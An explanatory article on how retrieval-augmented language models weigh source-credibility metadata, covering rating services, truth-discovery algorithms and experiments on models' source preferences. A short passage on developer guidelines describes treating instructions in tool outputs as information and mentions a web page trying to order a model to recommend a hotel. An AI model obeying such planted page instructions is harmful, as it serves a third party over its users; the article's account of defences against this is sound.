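# Source-credibility metadata for retrieved web documents: how language models use it and where it fails

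## What source-credibility metadata is and why retrieval needs it

Source-credibility metadata is information about who published a document and how reliable that publisher is, as distinct from the document's content. Examples include a newspaper's name at the top of a web page and an outside body's rating of that newspaper. This metadata matters for language models because many now search the web before they answer. A search can return an official notice, a news article and an anonymous post on the same question, and the answer depends on how much weight the model gives each one. One way to set that weight is to place a credibility label, a short rating such as high, medium or low, beside a document in the model's input.

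### How retrieval works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the name retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to a system that answers questions from fetched documents. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another, and a second network did the same for each question. The system scored passages by the inner product of their vectors with the question's vector (a number that is large when two vectors point the same way) and kept the few with the highest scores. A language model then read the question and those passages and wrote the answer.

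In that design, a passage with a higher relevance score also counted for more in the final answer. The system used relevance in place of trustworthiness, which mattered little while every passage came from the same encyclopedia. Systems now usually put all the passages into the model's input at once and leave the model to weigh them. The model also uses its internal knowledge, which is what it can state from training alone. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained it.

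Early RAG systems searched once per question, but current research agents search, read, and search again. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern and reports that, in 26,482 recorded runs of one such agent, 54.9% of the documents the agent opened came back in a later search. Of those reappearances, 44.3% were in first place. An unreliable page that ranks well therefore tends to appear more than once.

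A model may receive little information about each page. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for search in its Claude models, lists four fields for each result: the address, the title, the date of the last update and the encrypted content. It lists no field for an author or a rating. The address reveals the domain, and the title often includes the site's name. Developers can also list domains to allow or block, which amounts to a credibility label with two values.

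### Relevance and truth

A high retrieval score means that a passage is close in meaning to the question, but it is very weak evidence that the passage is true. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) compared each of 12 retrieval models with the general language model it was built from. Each test item had an opening sentence and four continuations, one true and three with a small factual error. The retrievers typically picked the true continuation 25–35% of the time, compared with 60–70% for the original language models and 25% for random guessing. Training the retrievers for similarity seems to have removed much of the original models' factual knowledge.

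The test is harsh, since the four candidates differ by only a word or two and retrievers aren't built to tell such sentences apart. But a web page with the wrong date differs from one with the right date in the same way. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 reword the true sentences to look as unlike the query as possible. On questions they had previously answered correctly, the two models in this test then picked the true sentence only about 30% of the time. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) similarly reports that whether a passage contained the answer often affected its score less than surface features such as brevity and literal word overlap.

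An obvious fix is to include the source's reliability in the ranking score. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity score by a reliability score for its source type. This raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72 on a collection of 120 health documents. They assumed that metadata would show which sources were poor, but identifying those sources is most of the problem on the open web.

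### Source credibility and message credibility

Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* that credibility can belong to a piece of content or to the source that spreads it. They separate signals in the content, such as emotional appeals and logical fallacies, from signals in the context, such as a domain's reputation. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has drafted more than 200 credibility signals but has not standardised them.

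*ReliableRAG* (2026) assesses message credibility by having a language model read a document and score its authenticity from 0 to 10. One sample document falsely says that the deal that gave the University of Oregon its mascot was for Mickey Mouse rather than Donald Duck. A reader who knows the mascot can reject this claim without checking who published it. Source credibility is most useful to readers who don't know the mascot, because they can otherwise judge only the style, and a false sentence can be as well written as a true one.

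In real documents, the influence of a source is hard to separate from the plausibility of its content, because reputable publishers also tend to write plausible things. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by using fictional people, buildings and events. They gave models two tables that differed in one detail, such as a birth date, with both versions equally plausible. They recorded the probability of each answer with no sources shown, then put a different source's name on each table and measured the change, which reflects the sources because the content stayed the same.

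### Five pages about a bridge

Take an invented case. A lorry driver asks an assistant when Ostrey Bridge closes to heavy vehicles, and the search returns five pages.

| Page | Closure date given | Metadata in view | Where the date came from (hidden from the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads agency's notice | 4 May | Government domain, date | The agency itself |
| Newspaper report | 4 May | Known outlet, named reporter, date | The notice |
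| Syndicated copy | 4 May | A second outlet's domain, same reporter | The newspaper report |
| Aggregator's rewrite | 4 May, for all traffic | Unfamiliar domain, no byline, the newest date | The syndicated copy |
| Anonymous forum post | 11 May | The forum's domain, a username | Unknown |

Nothing in the wording makes 4 May more plausible than 11 May, so message credibility doesn't help determine which date is right. The forum post and the other four pages are in a knowledge conflict, in this case between retrieved documents. If the model had also learned in training of an older plan to close the bridge in June, there would be a second kind of conflict, between the documents and the model's internal knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a taxonomy with a third kind, in which a model contradicts itself when a question is reworded, but that kind doesn't involve a retrieved source.

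Documents can conflict even when their sources are reliable. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts 5,781 test cases into six types of conflict, including misinformation, change over time and ambiguity. The seven models tested handled these conflicts poorly and leaned towards whichever evidence came first. The bridge case could easily be a conflict caused by change over time. If the work slipped by a week after the agency published its notice, the notice was accurate at first but is now out of date, and the forum post is correct. A high credibility label on the agency would then steer the model to the wrong date.

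### What metadata a page may carry

The publisher usually supplies the domain, the byline and the date. A service that scores news outlets may add a rating of the publisher, and a platform may add a badge, such as a tick beside a verified account.

Publishers supply much of their metadata in machine-readable form through Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that Google and other search companies founded in 2011. PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026) reports the first public figures on its use. The fields for author, publisher and publication date each appear on more than 10 million domains, but the field for a newsroom's fact-checking policy appears on 1,000 to 10,000.

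The large figures somewhat overstate how much useful metadata the web has. According to Schema.org's *About Usage Statistics*, a domain counts once however many of its pages use a term, so 10 million domains with an author field does not mean that most of their pages have one. Publishing software also generates much of the markup automatically, and a filled-in field may not identify anyone. *How the Top 50 US News Sites Handle Their Own JSON-LD* reproduces the markup of a BBC article whose author is a "Person" named "BBC Staff" with an empty link. Sites also supply all of these fields themselves, so an impostor can fill them in as easily as a newspaper can.

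### What must hold for a label to help

Between a page and a better answer there are five conditions, and a credibility label helps only if all of them hold.

1. Someone can identify the source. The forum post fails here, because a username on a forum doesn't reveal who wrote the post, and the forum's own domain reveals even less.
2. The source has a rating. A service that rates news outlets may have nothing on a roads agency, although the agency is the best authority on its own bridge.
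3. The rating fits this claim. Schuster and colleagues recall an experiment from 1951 in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A general rule that newspapers outrank individuals would get that case backwards.
4. The source originated the claim or passed it on faithfully. The aggregator fails, having turned a closure to heavy vehicles into a closure to everyone.
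5. The model acts on the label. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, found that the models of the time, ChatGPT included, responded only weakly to credibility labels in their input. Their remedy was credibility-aware generation (CAG), which fine-tunes a model to answer from labelled documents.

Even if each of the five conditions holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones hold, all five hold together only about 59% of the time. Some failures also do more damage than others. When the source is unknown or unrated, the model gets no label and is no worse off than before. But when the rating doesn't fit the claim, or the source has garbled what it copied, the model gets a wrong label that looks reliable.

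### Putting a number on a source

Standard probability theory gives a rule for how far a set of sources should move a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so even odds are 1 to 1. The prior odds are the odds before reading any source, and the posterior odds are the odds after reading all of them. Each LR is one source's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the source's statement is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources are independent, meaning that, whether the claim is true or false, an error by one source doesn't make an error by another more likely.

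Suppose a source judges a yes-or-no claim correctly with probability r, whether the claim is true or false. If the source affirms the claim, its likelihood ratio is r/(1 − r), which is 4 when r = 0.8. Starting from even odds, the posterior odds are then 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, so belief in the claim equals the reliability of the source. If a second independent source of the same quality also affirms the claim, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. A source that is right half the time has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. If a source denies the claim, the odds are divided by r/(1 − r) instead of multiplied by it.

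A credibility label is a coarse estimate of r, and the coarseness does the most harm at the top of the scale. The ratio is 9 for a source with r = 0.9 and 99 for one with r = 0.99, so a single "high" label for both obscures an elevenfold difference in how far each should move the odds.

Pages that copy one another are not independent evidence. If the four pages that give the date as 4 May each have an r of 0.8 and are treated as independent, the odds for that date are 256 to 1, a probability above 0.99. If the other three only repeat the agency's notice, the correct odds are still 4 to 1, and the forum post can then change the answer. If its author is a member of the bridge crew who is right 95 times in 100, the odds for 4 May drop to 4 to 19, a probability of about 0.17, but if the author is guessing, the odds don't change. The post's metadata doesn't show which is the case.

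The model's internal knowledge supplies the prior. If the model gives 4 May a probability of 0.1 before retrieval (odds of 1 to 9), a single source with r = 0.8 raises it only to about 0.31. The prior should enter the calculation once, but there is some reason to think it enters twice. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) gave eight retrievers pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they contained. The more strongly a retriever's underlying language model favoured one answer, the higher the retriever tended to score the sentence with that answer (correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.52). Such a retriever will tend to return pages that agree with what its language model already favours, and the answering model may then count that agreement as new evidence. The sentences came from templates with one-word answers, so the size of the effect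 on real web pages is uncertain. The answering model's prior also counts twice only to the extent that the two models learned the same things.

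## Where credibility ratings come from and how much of the web they cover

Most credibility ratings start with a person who reads some of a website's articles and fills in a scoring sheet. Researchers have also trained software to predict these ratings. Others have tried to estimate reliability from how often sources agree, without using human ratings. Human ratings come with the clearest reasons but cover only a small part of the web.

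### Human raters

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a US website that rates news outlets for political leaning and factual reporting. According to its *Methodology*, the factual score has four parts: failed fact checks over the past five years (40%), the quality of the outlet's sourcing (25%), transparency about owners and authors (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). A reviewer reads at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories. If one story in ten had a serious error, a sample of five would contain none of these errors about 59% of the time, so the rating depends heavily on fact checks published by other organisations. MBFC counts failed fact checks without adjusting for how much an outlet publishes, so three uncorrected failures lower the score by the same amount whether the outlet published a hundred stories or a hundred thousand.

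MBFC calculates its high, medium or low credibility label separately. An outlet gets up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for being near the political centre, up to 2 for traffic and 1 for having existed for ten years. It loses up to 2 if its country restricts the press. It needs 6 points for a "high" label. An old, popular, centrist outlet with a "mixed" factual record scores 7 and is labelled high, while a new, small, firmly left-wing or right-wing outlet with a "high" factual record scores 4 and is labelled medium. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which used these labels to judge the sources behind search answers, merged medium and low into one "low credibility" group, which would include the second outlet.

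NewsGuard is a New York company that scores news and information sites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine pass-or-fail criteria. Not publishing significant falsehoods is worth 22 points, and presenting information responsibly is worth 18. Correcting errors and separating news from opinion are worth 12.5 each, and honest headlines are worth 10. The other 25 points are for disclosing owners, advertising, editors and authors. NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. According to NewsGuard's *Report March 2026*, at least two editors check each analyst's draft, and a publisher can comment before NewsGuard fails the site on any criterion.

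The points can put two sites in the wrong order. A site that regularly publishes falsehoods normally fails the two criteria worth the most points, but if it passes the rest it scores 60 and is rated "credible with exceptions". A site with no significant falsehoods scores 57.5 and counts as unreliable if it runs no corrections, mixes news with opinion and doesn't name its owner, editor or writers. This reversal is probably uncommon, since sites that publish falsehoods rarely correct them. Neither service estimates r, the probability that a source is right about a claim, so a NewsGuard score of 90 doesn't mean that nine claims in ten are true.

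Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of sources they have repeatedly argued about. They rate these sources as generally reliable, marginally reliable, generally unreliable or deprecated. Editors should almost never cite a deprecated source. Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* states that the list isn't comprehensive, and sources that nobody disputes don't appear on it. Ratings can vary by topic and period. *Perennial sources list*, Wikipedia's article about the list, gives the example of the *New York Post*, which is rated marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. *Newsweek* has a separate rating for the years after 2013.

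### How far the raters agree

Lin, Lasser and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news outlets in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023). The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. After they filled in missing ratings statistically, a single underlying dimension accounted for 68% of the variation. Raters with different criteria therefore put outlets in roughly the same order.

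They agree less about individual outlets. These are some of the original ratings, which Lin and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Ad Fontes Media is another rating company, and the last column comes from a panel of professional fact-checkers.

| Outlet | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
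| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

A developer who labelled every outlet scoring above 0.6 as credible would accept Common Dreams using MBFC's rating but reject it using the fact-checkers' rating. The *Chicago Tribune*'s label would also change with the rating used. This can happen even when ratings are highly correlated, because correlation describes how similarly they order the outlets, while a label depends on whether an outlet's score is above the threshold.

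The agreement among raters is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Several raters reward the same practices, such as transparency and corrections, and may rely on the same published fact checks, so they are not independent sources, much like the four pages that gave the same date for Ostrey Bridge. Lin and colleagues accept that a bias shared by all the raters would remain in their combined score.

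Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* extends this approach by averaging dozens of published lists. Some of its inputs are ratings of single articles, which it converts into rewards and penalties for the domain. Others are crude, such as a world ranking of universities in which every institution gets the maximum score, on the assumption that leading universities publish credible information.

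### The dispute over political bias

Right-leaning outlets get worse ratings than left-leaning ones, and people disagree about why. *About This Data*, from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), counts 1,231 right-leaning and 527 left-leaning sources with low credibility in July 2026. MBFC attributes the gap partly to users submitting more right-leaning sites, and partly to networks of sites that imitate local newspapers without doing their own reporting. The number of right-leaning sites can't explain the whole gap, because MBFC lists about 1.3 right-leaning sources for every left-leaning one, excluding those near the centre, but 2.3 among sources with low credibility. The rest must come from differences between the sites themselves or from how raters judge them.

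*The Role of Search Engines* (2025), a study of search results on LGBTIQ+ topics, found a similar pattern in NewsGuard's scores. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. The researchers checked by hand for missing outlets in three countries and found no political pattern in the gaps. They concluded that many small right-wing American sites lack the editorial practices that NewsGuard scores.

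This is good evidence that NewsGuard applies its criteria evenly, but much weaker evidence that the criteria are the right ones, since a small partisan site can be accurate without publishing a corrections page. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), published in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, objects that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda above many American outlets and licenses those ratings to AI companies. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that NewsGuard's criteria leave out an outlet's political alignment, which ordinary users and experts both consider when they judge it. The study suggests that rating companies have a business interest in looking neutral.

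The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling the demand retaliation for its journalism. The FTC dropped the demand in April, after three large advertising groups agreed in settlements not to direct clients' spending by journalistic standards unless a client asks. A judge denied NewsGuard an injunction, and NewsGuard appealed, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). A developer who relies on a commercial rating therefore runs some risk that the service will shrink or change.

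### How much of the web has a rating

MBFC had 9,850 active sources in July 2026. *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (Luehring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) puts NewsGuard's database at about 12,000 news domains. The FTC says more than 35,000, but that figure counts "content publishers", and NewsGuard also rates television and podcasts. Science Feedback's merged list has 24,118 domains from more than 100 countries.

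Those numbers are small compared with the size of the web. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) measured political leaning using a dataset of over 129,000 domains that US Twitter users shared. Even if that dataset included every domain on Science Feedback's list, more than four-fifths of its domains would have no score. At least 10 million domains carry an author field in their markup, about 400 times as many as are on the list.

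People visit some domains more than others, though, and raters start with the popular ones. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) collected news results from Google and looked up each outlet in MBFC. Of the 3,082 British and American outlets, 951 (about 31%) had a political bias rating. Adding labels from a language model raised this to 41% of outlets, which supplied 72% of the results. MBFC had no ratings for most of the Brazilian outlets, so the researcher left Brazil out of that analysis.

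Coverage is lower when the links aren't all news. In *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025), about 6.2 million posts contained a link. NewsGuard had scored the linked site in 16% of them, and MBFC had a political rating for it in 13.6%. Many of the other links presumably went to videos, shops and personal pages, which search engines also return.

A listed source may also have an incomplete entry. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, reported that 29 of 40 sampled sources had an MBFC report, but 9 of those reports were incomplete, so only half the sample had a full report. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

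On the bridge question, a rating service would probably cover the newspaper and perhaps the outlet that syndicated its story, but probably not the aggregator. NewsGuard would not score the forum, even if it were well known, because NewsGuard describes platforms where users publish directly instead of scoring them.

### Predicting a rating

One way to fill the gaps is to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on outlets that already have ratings. In *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, Burdisso and colleagues (2024) estimated reliability from how news sites connect to one another on the web. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with journalists' scores. Converted into labels, the estimates had a macro F1 score of 81 out of 100. F1 falls when a classifier misses members of a category or adds wrong ones, and the macro version weights each category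 equally. An older idea is to treat a politically mixed readership as a sign of quality, as did a study of 3,765 news sites described by Nieman Lab.

Wikipedia's edit history is another signal, because editors tend to remove citations to sources they distrust. In *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, D'Ignazi and colleagues (2024) predicted reliability from how articles use a domain. How long a domain stayed in articles was among the best predictors. Macro F1 was about 0.80 in English and other large editions and 0.65 in mid-sized ones, while results varied in small editions. The method works worst in the languages that also have the fewest human ratings.

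A developer can also ask a language model to rate the outlet. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with those of human experts. The models evidently share errors, so polling several would correct less than one might hope. All nine favoured liberal US outlets by default, and assigning a model a partisan identity in the prompt shifted its ratings strongly towards that side. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones may do better.

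Larger models in that study declined more often when they lacked information, while smaller ones made more mistakes. But declining can leave many outlets unlabelled. In the Google audit, the researcher asked GPT-4o for the political leaning of the 2,131 outlets that MBFC hadn't rated and allowed it to decline. It labelled 307, about 14%. The labels held up in a spot check, but the model lacked information about most of the outlets that most needed a label.

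These predictors all learn from MBFC's ratings, so they can at best reproduce those ratings, including any bias they contain. Their reported accuracy measures how well they match MBFC.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

The methods that don't use ratings start from a circular rule: good sources state true facts, and true facts come from good sources. *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web* (Yin, Han and Yu, 2007) turns this rule into an algorithm called TruthFinder.

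1. Give every website the same starting trustworthiness, such as 0.9.
2. Calculate each claim's confidence as 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)…(1 − tₙ), where the t's are the trustworthiness of the sites that state it. Two sites at 0.9 give 0.99.
3. Raise that confidence if similar claims about the same thing have support, and lower it if conflicting ones do.
4. Set each site's trustworthiness to the average confidence of its claims.
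5. Repeat from step 2 until the numbers settle.

On lists of book authors from online bookshops, TruthFinder was right more often than a simple majority vote. However, its formula can give high confidence to claims backed only by weak sources. When five sites that are each right half the time agree, the formula gives a confidence of 0.97 before the adjustments in step 3, whereas the odds rule gives their agreement no weight.

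Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) applied the idea at web scale in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. Their software extracted simple facts from pages, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as a person, "nationality" and a country. Extraction software makes many mistakes, so to avoid counting these against a page, the model estimated separately whether the page stated the fact and whether the fact was true. It then set a source's accuracy to the average probability that its facts were true, giving less weight to doubtful extractions, and repeated the process. From 2.8 billion extracted facts, it scored 119 million pages, thousands of times as many pages as MBFC has sources. Some popular gossip sites that ranked high on incoming links scored low on accuracy. But the method needs pages that state several plain facts, and an opinion column or a forum thread may have almost none.

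*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies the same loop to retrieval. Its method, Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG), starts with a set of test questions and doesn't require their correct answers.

1. For each question, a language model answers once per source, reading only that source's documents. It answers "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant.
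2. A second program discards answers that the documents don't support, and a third groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. Every source starts with a weight of 1, and the answer with the most total weight wins.
4. A source's estimated reliability, ŵ, is the share of its answers that match the winners. "I don't know" doesn't count.
5. The source's new weight is v = Nŵ − 1, where N is the number of sources. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until the weights stop changing.

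With six sources, one that matched the winning answer on 89 of the 100 test questions it answered has ŵ = 0.89 and a weight of 6 × 0.89 − 1 = 4.34. A source with ŵ = 1/6, the rate expected from guessing among six answers, has a weight of zero.

In one example, Hwang and colleagues queried six sources about when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* began. Three gave no answer. One with ŵ = 0.89 gave the correct answer, November 2017, and two with ŵ = 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018. A simple majority vote picks 2018, but weighted voting picks 2017 because its single vote has a weight of 4.34, while the two votes for 2018 have weights of 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48.

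These weights still undervalue very reliable sources. With six sources, one with a reliability of 0.9 gets a weight of 4.4, and one with a reliability of 0.99 gets 4.94, only 12% more. Under the odds rule for a yes-or-no claim, votes should be combined by adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios, which would give the second source about twice the weight of the first.

In tests on three question sets with simulated sources, RA-RAG consistently beat majority voting and ordinary retrieval. With 1,000 sources, consulting only the four most reliable ones that had an answer cut the text processed by 99% and lowered accuracy slightly, from 0.780 to 0.768.

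Hwang and colleagues then tested the method on real sources, using Google News to check the claims of two politicians and one X account that posts breaking news. The estimated reliabilities were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, close to the true values of 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. The method judged about 94% of the politicians' claims correctly, but those claims came from a fact-checking site and had plenty of news coverage. It judged 80% of the account's more recent claims correctly. The researchers expect it to work less well on specialised topics, where there is less to check against.

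CrEst goes further and dispenses with test questions. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, score the documents retrieved for a single question by how close they are to one another. A program turns each document into a vector and measures the squared distances between them. It assumes an unseen "true" document that lies close to most of the others. For any three documents i, j and k, the squared distance from i to the true document is then

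½(dᵢⱼ + dᵢₖ − dⱼₖ)

and the credibility of i is 1 divided by that distance. Suppose documents A and B are 2 apart and C is 6 from each. A and B are then each 1 from the truth and have a credibility of 1, while C is 5 away and has a credibility of 0.2. The program repeats this with several vector models, then either writes the scores into the prompt as low, medium or high or uses them to scale how much attention the language model pays to each document.

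The gains were uneven. With labels in the prompt, Mistral 7B improved from 59.7% to 64.3% on a set of real search questions. Gemma 7B rose from 48.8% to 70.3% on one set but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on another. On Mistral Nemo, a method that has the model reason about each document did better than labeling on all four short-answer sets.

It is also doubtful how much of this reflects credibility. Given the weakness that Wu and colleagues found in such vectors, two notices that differ only in whether they say 4 May or 11 May would probably have nearly identical vectors. CrEst clearly separated documents that contained the answer from those that didn't, but a good relevance filter would do that too. Adila and colleagues ran a closer test of credibility by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one in some documents. In that test, the method's lead over its rival was modest on two of three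 models.

All four methods give higher scores to sources that agree with each other, so they fail when sources copy one another. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that CrEst can give high scores to bad documents when most of the retrieved documents are unreliable. RA-RAG has a similar weakness because its first vote is unweighted. If most sources repeat the same falsehood, they win that vote, and the next step rates them as more reliable.

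### One score for a whole domain

Human raters and most classifiers score whole domains, although a model using those scores has to judge individual claims. Lin and colleagues point out that a domain score treats everything on a site as equally good, which is rarely true. Poor sites often reprint accurate news agency stories, and a low score would count against those too.

Suppose an outlet is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on medicine, which makes up a tenth of its output. Its overall record implies a likelihood ratio of 19 (0.95/0.05). For a medical claim, the correct ratio is 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so a model that used the overall figure would overstate the odds that the claim is true by a factor of more than twelve. Such errors will be most common on disputed questions, because sources seldom conflict about the easy facts that make up most of an outlet's record.

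Ratings can also mislead because they change over time. NewsGuard reports that more than 2,230 sites improved their practices after its analysts contacted them, so a site's current score may be too high for articles published before the change. According to a summary of *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, a few very popular outlets, including Breitbart and the German tabloid *Bild*, score near the 60-point cut-off, so a small re-rating can move all their articles from one category to the other. The study recommends using the full score instead of a yes-or-no label.

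Rating smaller units would fit individual claims better. Wikipedia's editors rate some outlets separately by topic, and RA-RAG can treat a single account or politician as a source. But a smaller unit provides fewer claims to judge it by. A writer who is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten claims in a row right, and one who is right 99% of the time has a 90% chance. Ten correct claims are therefore only weak evidence of which kind of writer made them, though the second deserves far more weight.

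## How language models respond to source labels without special training

Language models react to the name of a source even without training to use credibility labels. In controlled tests, they favour official bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals. However, stating a claim twice often reverses this ranking. Models also repeat claims from sources that they would rate as unreliable if asked, even after a warning to ignore such sources.

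### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, including how they should handle material from the web. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) classes search results, shared documents and the output of software tools as "conversational inputs". Anthropic asks Claude to use judgment about all of them. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Claude should treat instructions inside an input as information. If a user shares an email that contains a command, Claude should take the command into account without simply obeying it.

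The passage doesn't explain how to recognise an unreliable website or how heavily to discount one. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith list how to weigh search results among the topics on which Anthropic might give more specific guidelines. Anthropic may use some of these guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude has a more exact rule.

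Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the first version of the spec, which put tools at the bottom of a chain of command, below the platform, the developer and the user. That version required models to assume that tool outputs contained untrusted data and to treat any instructions in them as information.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is meant to help models use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk.

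The revision also added a section on context, which covers tool results, files and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, a model should weigh the benefit of using context against the risk that it is out of date, misread or unsuitable for the audience, rather than use it just because it is available. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

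The firmest of these rules concern commands. They cover a web page that tells the model to recommend a particular hotel, because a web page has no authority to give orders. They help much less with the forum post that gives 11 May as the closing date of Ostrey Bridge. The post contains no command, so the model already treats it as information and must decide how much to trust it. OpenAI's point about outdated material is the most relevant here, but a model can apply it only if it notices that the agency's notice might be old.

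### Isolating the effect of the source

Schuster and colleagues tested how models weigh sources when they aren't told how to. They took the 373 fictional entities introduced earlier and changed one attribute at a time, such as a budget or a profession, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. One researcher checked every altered value by hand and removed the implausible ones, such as a marital status other than single for a child.

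They also invented the sources, of four types:

- Government agencies had names such as "Civil Registry of" followed by a fictional place.
- Newspapers had names built from common patterns in real US titles, such as "The … Herald", again with a fictional place.
- Social media users had random handles such as @GrantedMortal7505.
- Private individuals had common American first and last names.

A model can't have learned the track record of a newspaper that doesn't exist, so its response to the name must come from the type of source or the wording of the name.

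Each model had to answer a question about the two tables with A or B. The researchers call the resulting change in probability the source preference:

source preference = P(A with sources shown) − P(A with no sources shown)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source label. If labeling table A with a government agency's name and table B with a social media handle raises that to 0.75, the preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. The researchers presented every pair in both orders because models often favor a particular position. The final figure is the average over all pairs.

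This measure doesn't translate directly into a likelihood ratio. Rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and from 0.75 to 0.95 both count as 20 points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 2.3 and the second by about 6.3. The measure shows which source a model favours, but it is a poor guide to how much weight the model gives that source as evidence.

### The ranking

The test covered 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All 13 favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, government ranked first in the combined ranking and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users below them. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings averaged 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings.

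This ranking is a sensible default for a question about a bridge closure, but it won't suit every question. Schuster and colleagues don't present it as the correct one. They point out that private interests can capture or lobby institutions, and that individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account.

The preference for any named source over none is less reassuring, because a random handle made a table more persuasive despite giving almost no information about who wrote it. If the same holds for web pages, a site could gain influence over an answer by adding an invented byline, which takes little effort.

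All the models also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, women, older people, and newspapers from the same place as the subject of the table.

Language models also have preferences among real outlets that tests with invented outlets can't reveal. Schuster and colleagues cite two studies of such preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) found that language models acting as agents systematically prefer some sources over others of the same type in news, academic research and online shopping. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai et al., 2025) found that political bias strongly influenced which news articles models cited. Removing all ratings from the input therefore doesn't make a model neutral, because the outlets' names remain.

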